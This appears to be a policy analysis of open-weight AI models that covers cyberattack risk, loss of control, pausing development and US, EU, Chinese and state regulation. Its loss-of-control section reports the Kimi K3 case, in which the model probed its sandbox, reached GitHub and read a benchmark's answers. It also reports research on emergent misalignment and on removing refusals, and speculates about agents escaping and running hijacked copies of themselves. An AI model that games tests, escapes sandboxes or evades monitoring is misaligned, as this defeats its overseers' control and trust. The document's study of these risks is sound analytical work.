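By mid-2027, anyone will have been able to download GLM-5.3 for about ten months and Kimi K3.1 Pro for about eight. That is long enough for criminal groups to build tools around them and for investigators to report on the first major cases. The observations below would be informative. Their selection is an inference from the evidence so far, and the two sides have not agreed on them as a test.

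| What to look at | Would favour the critics | Would favour Lambert's view |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic reports on major attacks | Investigators repeatedly recover open models or their logs, and find that the attackers lacked the skill to succeed without them | Investigators who can tell what attackers used mostly find stolen passwords, deceived employees or closed models |
| Attacks during the patch gap | Criminals routinely attack browsers and servers within a day or two of a published fix | Faster updates keep such attacks rare |
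| Share of known flaws that attackers exploit | It rises well above 1.4%, even as the total grows | It stays level or falls |
| Damage to essential services | Hospitals, utilities or payment systems suffer more long outages from attacks by less skilled groups | Companies spend more on security, but outages stay near earlier levels |
| Use by defenders | Most important repairs come from restricted closed models | Small projects and investigators make important repairs with open models after closed ones refuse or are unavailable to them |

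The timing of attacks could help separate the effect of open models from other causes. If attacks began to rise in the spring of 2026 and kept rising at the same pace after August, improvements in closed models or other causes would more likely explain the rise. A sharp increase a few months after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, especially in attacks by groups that closed providers had banned, would point more strongly to open release.

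Useful evidence about open models' role in cyberattacks depends on victims and security companies recording which AI tools they find after a break-in, and publishing those findings even when they weaken their own side of the argument. Some other evidence would be of little use. An increase in discovered flaws could mean that defenders are searching harder, and a benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test, not how often people use it to cause harm. A single enormous theft would also be a poor guide unless investigators could say what the model had contributed.

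## Does openness help or hinder the control of advanced AI?

People would carry out the cyberattacks that critics fear from GLM-5.3. But AI systems could also act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them, and if they were capable enough, they might be impossible to stop. Researchers call this loss of control. Openness lets more people study how to keep AI under control, but it may leave the leading developer less time to do that work.

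### Bostrom's analysis

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom believed his *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first academic paper on the question. By openness he mostly meant promptly publishing source code and research, so his argument applies better to training recipes than to finished weights. He divided the long-term danger into two problems: the control problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem of getting the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good.

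His main worry concerns the control problem:

1. If developers share their code and science, the main remaining differences between them are computing power and data.
2. More developers can then stay close to the leader.
3. A leader with a small margin can't stop to make its system safe without giving up the lead.
4. The more rivals there are, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

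Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and can be built only after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead could not. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

Politically, openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, but it also means more independent parties have to coordinate. If a future technology made attack easy and defence nearly impossible, one of the many parties holding it would eventually use it, perhaps by accident.

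Bostrom also thought openness could help with control. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their AI can do but less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders might correct them. He favoured sharing safety methods and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans. He thought publishing code and science early would do less harm than publishing them late, provided the developer could stop in time. OpenAI took roughly that route. But Bostrom points out that a developer that keeps the option to stop publishing has made no credible promise to share the results.

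### How the steps have held up

Publishing methods spreads them quickly, as the projects that rebuilt parts of DeepSeek-R1 showed. Still, Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI progress, and recent events support him. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. Much of that work happens inside closed companies and doesn't depend on anyone publishing a recipe. If Dean Ball is right that open weights discourage investment, openness could even slow progress.

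The leader's margin over open models is now about as small as Bostrom feared. Six months of extra safety work would use up most or all of the four-to-seven-month lead that AISI measured in cyber ability.

It is harder to say how much of this closeness comes from openness. Some Chinese developers have also distilled closed models. Closed companies are even closer to one another, so if Anthropic stopped for six months today, it would probably lose its lead to OpenAI before any open developer caught up.

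The prediction about computing power has held up well. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But published weights also reduce the advantage of having more computing power, because they contain the results of training that somebody else paid for. They therefore make the race closer than sharing code and science alone would.

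Some supporters of openness hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check, even if people lost control of one. Bostrom doubted this, because systems built from the same code might all have the same flaw. Tse and colleagues describe a current version of the problem, in which a large share of products are built on a few open models, and a flaw in one model, such as an ability to game monitoring, can spread to every product that uses it.

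### Safety research that needed weights or training data

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, gives the clearest examples of safety research that outsiders could not do through an ordinary API. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and, in each model, found a single pattern that separated the two. Removing the pattern made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

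A customer of a closed service could have counted refusals but not found or altered the pattern behind them. The finding is useful for control because it shows how shallow refusal training can be, but it also gave people with the same access an easy way to strip safeguards from open models.

The evidence is more mixed in research on how misalignment arises, meaning how models come to behave in ways their developers did not intend. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the discovery didn't require open weights, although they also reproduced the effect in an open Qwen model.

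Explaining emergent misalignment required access to model weights. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found an internal pattern linked to misalignment in one fine-tuned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing that pattern also reduced the bad behaviour in versions trained on different data. OpenAI could do similar work on GPT-4o because it had the weights, but outsiders could not.

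Researchers can answer other questions only if they control the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding more text about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. They couldn't have run this experiment through an ordinary closed service, which doesn't let customers choose the pretraining data, or with only the finished weights of an existing model. This kind of research benefits most from published data and training code.

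Open models are useful even to a company that has its own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in August in which AI agents acted as safety researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

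Anthropic could have run the agents on small models of its own, so it didn't strictly need open ones. But small open models take little compute to train repeatedly, and other researchers can test the same fixes on the same weights. A fine-tuning service would have allowed only the methods its provider supported.

These results may not carry over to the systems that worry people most. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that working on their alignment felt like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Small open models are more capable than that comparison suggests, but the doubt partly applies to them. A fix for deception in a small model may fail in a model that recognises when researchers are testing it.

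Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's. They could examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, which is more than open weights allow. This is close to the partial openness that Bostrom recommended in 2017. However, only a few people would have this access.

### Do open recipes make a pause useless?

In his September essay, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with five elements, including a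 speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A pause by one company therefore achieves little while its closed rivals continue, whatever open developers do.

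A pause by all the leading American companies would be different, because their nearest rivals would then be Chinese developers, most of which publish their weights. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei's July statement also calls for a crackdown on distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies build much better models than they otherwise could with their chips. His plan for keeping the American lead depends much more on restricting chips than on keeping recipes secret.

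How long the leaders could pause depends on how fast the others keep moving:

length of pause = lead ÷ followers' speed

Here a speed of 1 means that the followers advance at their previous rate. Suppose the lead is four months:

- If followers keep their speed, the leaders can pause for 4 / 1 = 4 months.
- If shared recipes and weights make followers 50% faster, the leaders can pause for 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 months.
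- If followers slow to half speed because they have no newer model to copy, the leaders can pause for 4 / 0.5 = 8 months.

The speeds are invented, and nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Closed companies began each recent era of language models, which suggests that followers would slow down without these companies. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on a test of command-line work suggests that followers can also make some progress alone.

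None of these cases gives Amodei the year or two he wants. Even if every recipe stayed secret, he would get it only if followers agreed to slow down or ran short of chips. Openness would make an agreement to slow down harder to enforce, because more groups could continue development from published weights. For example, a ban on new pretraining runs would not have prevented GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made without any new pretraining.

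More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare to coordinate with other countries on pacing automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Inspectors could watch a few large data centres more easily than thousands of groups fine-tuning downloaded models.

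### Could an open model build its own successor?

People who want a slowdown worry most about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says the company had not reached that point. By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, but he meant a trend of AI doing a growing part of the work. The arguments about open models mostly concern the fully autonomous version.

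The case that open weights matter little here comes from danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on LessWrong:

1. Current open models are not intelligent enough to improve themselves, and cannot work for long enough at a time.
2. Laboratories outside the frontier lack the computing power that training and research require.
3. The closed laboratories' private models are far ahead in AI research, and their lead is probably growing.
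4. Therefore the urgent task is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require a ban on open weights.

The writer works at a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but there is evidence for each premise. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed most of Amazon's longest software tasks, so neither is likely to run a research programme by itself.

A rough calculation supports the point about computing power. A group that rents 1,000 chips for a year gets:

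1,000 × 24 × 365 ≈ 8.8 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $17.5 million. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 1.4 million chip-hours, so the group could repeat that training about six times, but would then have no chip-hours left to run its AI researchers. Training a frontier model takes far more. But the premise doesn't hold for everyone who can download a model. A government or cloud company might have large data centres but no strong model of its own, and open weights would give it one.

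As evidence that the lead is growing, danielms cites an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If open models stayed four months behind while the leaders moved twice as fast, the difference in ability would double.

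Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for lack of evidence that open release makes it worse, but they cite no study that looked for such an effect. Evidence would also be scarce while no open model can escape control in a serious way, so its absence now is weak evidence about future models. Some of the accidents they do include resemble loss of control, such as a user weakening a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

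The dispute over when a company may use its own new model shows how open weights could change the calculation. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 days before a new model may help train its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start that period only when the public gets access to the model. He reasons that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't use it for self-improvement, which is riskier.

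That ranking of the risks makes sense when a company offers a model as a service, because the company can limit what customers do. It doesn't hold if the company publishes the weights of a model capable of self-improvement. Anyone with enough chips could then use the model from the first day to build a successor, so public release would bring the greater risk that Patel wants companies to postpone.

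### The Kimi K3 escape

Critics reply that nobody can recall a capable open agent if it gets out of control. A reported incident in the summer of 2026 makes this scenario seem more plausible. Moonshot's Kimi K3 "escaped a cybersecurity test environment and reached the open internet", according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

The security firm Frontier Security ran Kimi K3 on a cybersecurity benchmark in a sandbox that blocked most websites. According to the firm's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, the model probed the network and found that it could still reach GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It copied the benchmark's official files from there and read the solution instead of solving the task. Frontier Security called this "a classic case of specification gaming",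 which means meeting the literal goal in a way the designers did not intend.

The sandbox's configuration let the model through without it breaking any protection. Nothing in the firm's account suggests that the model copied itself elsewhere or resisted being shut down. It also didn't need exceptional skill, since UK AISI / CAISI had found its hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models. The incident shows that a model of this level will use a route its testers forgot to close, but not that openness made the escape more likely. The more serious breakout that summer, into Hugging Face's systems, involved OpenAI's closed models, and Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

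Openness matters more once an agent is out of control. A closed developer can shut down the service its agents run on, so an agent could survive only if it got its weights out of the company's computers. An open model's weights are already on public websites, so an agent would only have to find somewhere to run another copy.

For now, that is a considerable obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eighteen 80-gigabyte chips even when compressed, which at $2 per chip-hour would cost:

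18 × $2 × 24 × 365 ≈ $315,000 a year for each copy

A network of hijacked laptops couldn't practically run a frontier reasoning model. To run one, an AI agent would have to rent or break into data-centre machines, whose owners might notice that their chips were busy. But human attackers have reportedly already installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, so the technique is plausible.

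### When the arguments would reverse

Each of these arguments depends on how capable open models are. The levels below are inferences from the evidence, and nobody has measured them.

Safety research is a reason to release a model openly as long as the model can't cause a catastrophe by itself. It would become a reason to keep a model closed if the model could obtain computers, run copies of itself on them and replace the copies that people shut down. Scientists would have even more reason to study such a model, but they would need to do it in secure facilities. Until models have these abilities, the case for releasing stronger ones grows if important failures appear only in them, because research on small models would miss those failures.

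Open recipes have little effect on a pause while competition among closed companies is the main obstacle to it. They would matter much more if the leading companies had agreed to slow down and an open model could do most of the work of an experienced AI researcher. A group with a published recipe still needs people who can choose settings and keep a large training run going. An open model with this expertise would let groups outside the agreement keep advancing even with no leader to copy.

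The argument that open models can't improve themselves would fail if an open model could complete weeks-long research projects without help, and if useful improvements came from experiments that fit on a few thousand chips. Both conditions are necessary, because even a model that was a brilliant researcher would make slow progress with too few chips, as a human would. Closed laboratories will probably build a model this capable first, and their models may be far ahead by the time an open one reaches the same level. That lead would make it harder for the open model's users to overtake the laboratories, but it wouldn't make the open model easier to control.

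The inability to recall a model becomes critical when an agent can take over suitable computers faster than their owners can remove it. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's were in July could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Adding the four-to-seven-month lag in cyber ability gives a rough date for open models:

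6 + 4 = 10 months, to 12 + 7 = 19 months

That would be between July 2027 and April 2028. The estimate assumes that Amodei is right about closed models and that the lag stays the same. These dates would be too early if the closed companies' lead is growing, as danielms believes, or if the agents also have to find data-centre chips to run on.

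## Can governments stop or steer an open release?

Before an open model is published, a government can make the developer test it, delay its release or keep it closed. After publication, the government can only regulate the people who host, adapt and use the copies. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so officials in Washington and Brussels have little control over them before publication.

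### What Washington has done

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered the previous autumn. The report considered marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for warning signs and prepare to act if they appeared.

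The Biden administration restricted some model weights in January 2025, through an export rule covering advanced chips and the strongest closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that the rule broadly excluded published weights. This was consistent with older law, since American export controls generally don't cover freely available information. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and the entry for it in the AGORA database of AI laws, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, lists it as defunct.

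President Trump set out his own policy in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June. The order directed the National Security Agency to decide how much hacking ability makes a system a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of AI models.

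Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented and reports that a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it.

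OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and got approval for a wider launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that such pressure makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The pressure works because a closed developer can switch its model off, which a developer can't do once it has published a model.

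The White House showed AI companies the finished framework on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says the framework asks for pre-release testing only of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, although the government might review one later if its abilities increased sharply. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also states that it should not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

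The administration has not published the text, so accounts of the exemption rest on what people who saw the document told reporters. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed what the text covers as unknown to outsiders.

Critics of the exemption accept that Washington should not ban open models but see no reason to leave them out of testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that any good reason for supervising closed models applies to open ones too. Testers can remove an open model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure what the model can do without them. This answers the common objection that testing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes.

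The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, partly because federal agencies can adapt open models without depending on one supplier. But it also asks the government to publish which kinds of model ability would trigger its interest, and developers to provide repeatable tests and file hashes. A hash is a short code that identifies exact copies of a file. It can show whether a download matches the original, but it can't link an altered copy to the original, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

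The administration would need authority from Congress to go further and require a licence for release. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the June order cites no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and expects courts to block any attempt to impose it without one. The constitution's protection of free speech might be another obstacle. In disputes over encryption software that began in the 1990s, federal courts held that source code can be protected speech. A training recipe, which people read and learn from, probably has a stronger claim to that protection than a file of weights.

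### Where the idea of banning Chinese models stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has not banned Chinese open models. Officials have considered several ways to restrict them:

- **Liability for hosts.** In 2025 the administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios.
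- **Trade restrictions.** The Commerce Department has weighed adding developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology through distillation.
- **A ban.** In late August Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported that the White House was considering one despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies.
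- **Disclosure.** In November officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use.

Nvidia's July letter was the most visible opposition. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observed that none of the first signatories sold a closed frontier model, so a ban would have removed products they used or supported without removing a competitor. The signatories accepted that the government may act against unlawful copying of closed models, but wanted it to use "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", according to the copy published by Microsoft (2026).

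*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the Commerce Department had not added any developer to the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

The disclosure plan is milder still. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as a way to discourage reliance on Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

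On the day that report appeared, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace, and warned that models would be harder to remove because people can adapt and rename them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an AI "bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

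These are recommendations, and industry is resisting further limits. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

An Entity List ban might have little effect. Z.ai, which the House committees call Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, such as chips, and doesn't by itself forbid downloading a file the company has given away.

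### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, before or when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

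All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also protect unreleased weights from theft, but the law doesn't forbid them to publish those weights. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking these rules, but it can't refuse permission for a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires much the same of large developers, except that they must report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state exempts open weights, so Meta and Amazon would have to comply if their open models crossed the computing threshold.

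Many foreign open models probably fall below it. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights for each token, so by the six-operations rule its developer could pretrain it on this many tokens before reaching the threshold:

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens for the main pretraining run of its MAI model. California's compute total also includes reinforcement learning, so Kimi may be closer to the threshold than pretraining alone suggests. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million is far too low for the law's heavier duties to apply, regardless of how capable its models are.

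### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. Uploading the weights to a public site that Europeans can use counts as making the model available. Developers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

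An open-source developer is exempt from these duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because the weights reveal neither.

The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report major incidents. Publishing the weights does not reduce these risks. The Act's preamble adds that compliance may be harder after an open release, so it recommends that developers notify the Commission early.

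The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model with as many active weights as Kimi would cross it after training on about 16 trillion tokens. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so most new open models near the frontier probably lose the exemption.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also define "open source" more strictly than many developers do. People must be free to use, change and share the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or requires large users to obtain a separate commercial licence, but it can require users to credit the developer. GLM-5.2's MIT licence meets this definition, while Kimi K3's licence appears not to because of its revenue condition. The definition doesn't require developers to publish their training data or code, so the exemption gives them no reason to release a full recipe.

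The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though the developer of an open model could only take down its own page.

### China, where most of the weights come from

China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must control the content such a service generates and, in many cases, register the service with the authorities. Posting weights for foreigners to download doesn't by itself trigger those duties.

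In September 2025, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that flaws can spread from widely reused open models. The framework is advisory, and it encourages developers and open-source communities to manage these risks but does not call on them to stop publishing.

Chinese policy generally favours open release. The House committees quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But in July 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The Ministry of Commerce had held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits, including on unreleased models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The Straits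 Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the aims are to protect national security and keep control of the technology.

No limits have stopped the main releases so far. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights within the next month or so, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November. If Beijing did impose limits, they would address some of the critics' worries about public misuse, since fewer attackers could get the models, but they would not address Amodei's greater fear that an authoritarian government might have the most powerful AI to itself.

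### Whom each rule binds

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it can do about open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report | Advice from 2024 | Nobody | Recommended monitoring |
| August framework | In use, voluntary | American developers of closed models that take part | Exempts American open models |
| Ban on Chinese models | Considered, not adopted | Hosts, cloud providers and business users, depending on the design | Could limit commercial use in the United States |
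| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Companies that use them | Could discourage use |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force; from January 2027 | Developers above the thresholds | Require published safety information, but cannot block a release |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers, and people who modify a model very heavily | Requires tests and risk reduction above 10²⁵ operations |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Companies serving the mainland public | Don't cover publication by itself |
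| American hacking laws | In force | Users | Punish attacks made with any model |

### Following one model through its copies

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 50 trillion tokens and publishes it under the MIT licence. The computation is:

6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three times the European threshold and under a third of California's. The outcomes below are inferences from the rules.

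Before anyone has copied the model, only China could reliably stop its release, because the developer's staff, offices and computers are there. The EU could demand safety tests, since the model will be available to Europeans and its permissive licence no longer exempts it. But a developer with no European business may ignore the demand, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. California's law doesn't apply, and the American framework covers only closed American models.

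**The first public copy.** The developer uploads the model to Hugging Face, an American company that must obey American law. Congress could pass a law that lets officials order Hugging Face to remove it, but they would have to act within hours. At half a byte to a byte per weight, a model of this class might take up 744 gigabytes. On a connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes:

744 × 8 / 1 = 5,952 seconds, or about 1 hour 40 minutes

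Anyone who has downloaded a model can put the file on a server in another country. GLM-5.3 is downloaded roughly 410,000 times a month. If each of those downloads were a separate copy and authorities deleted 99.9% of them, about 410 would remain, and any one of them could be used to distribute the model again.

**Copies at cloud companies** are the easiest to regulate, even after thousands of downloads, because the hosts have addresses, customers and money to lose. A rule on hosts could remove the model from most American businesses, since few own the hardware to run it. It could also require hosts to screen requests. An attacker could still use a host abroad. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that miss their aims, but argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

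**Renamed copies.** An American start-up could fine-tune the model and sell it under a new name. AsiaOne reports that the coding company Anysphere has already built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A disclosure rule would work if the start-up was honest, but its customers might pass the model on without knowing its origin. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original computation. The threshold here is 10²⁵ operations. The s1 project's fine-tuning used about seven chip-hours, which at the rate estimated for DeepSeek-V3's chips is roughly a millionth of that. Someone who fine-tunes the model to strip out its safeguards would therefore fall far below the threshold.

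**Private copies.** Rules on developers and hosts don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own machines. Governments can only punish what that person does with it. Trump's June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI. That may deter attackers whom American police can reach, but many are outside their reach. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks this autumn using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. A Korean law on AI developers would have had little effect on that attack.

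A government's ability to limit the use of a released model depends more on where the copies are than on how many exist. Rules on the sites that host the model can still reduce ordinary use after a million downloads, but the government can't control even a single copy held by a capable attacker abroad.

### Is restriction worth attempting?

The simplest argument against restricting open models is that it's futile. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models partly because it would mostly stop people who obey the law. Khawam partly agrees, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These include advanced chips, which Chinese developers need to train stronger models, and weights that a company has not yet published.

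Supporters of the futility argument sometimes overstate it. A law doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. Many would-be attackers lack the skill or money to run a large model themselves, and some of them would give up if hosts screened requests. But they are also the people least likely to cause a catastrophe. Well-funded groups can run the model themselves, so a screening rule works worst against the attackers who matter most.

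Opponents also argue that restrictions would harm only domestic developers. If Washington made Amazon hold back Ergo, American customers would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model from a company the rule wouldn't cover. Just Security makes a related criticism of a proposal to restrict open releases by American developers, arguing that controls may delay competitors but don't create new technology. The opponents' argument is strong while the best open models are Chinese, but it would weaken if an American company took the lead, because there might then be no equal substitute abroad.

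The August exemption spares American open developers a delay, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that its treatment of open models could also help Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks officials seem more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

Supporters of restriction can answer that delay is valuable even when the model eventually gets out. Defenders used the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to find thousands of flaws, and might have fixed more with another month. But holding back one model only gains time until somebody else publishes a comparable one:

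time gained = the shorter of (length of the hold, time until a comparable model is public)

A 30-day hold on Ergo would have gained no time, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been public for almost four weeks when Amazon released Ergo. The same hold on Kimi would have gained nearly the full 30 days, since Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days after its release. Moonshot could have chosen to wait, as Z.ai did for two weeks. Beijing could also have made it wait, but Washington could not.

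A hold also keeps the model from defenders, unless the developer gives them early access, but it would burden a developer much less than a ban would. An American rule of this kind would start to gain time if the leading open model were American, or if China adopted a similar rule.
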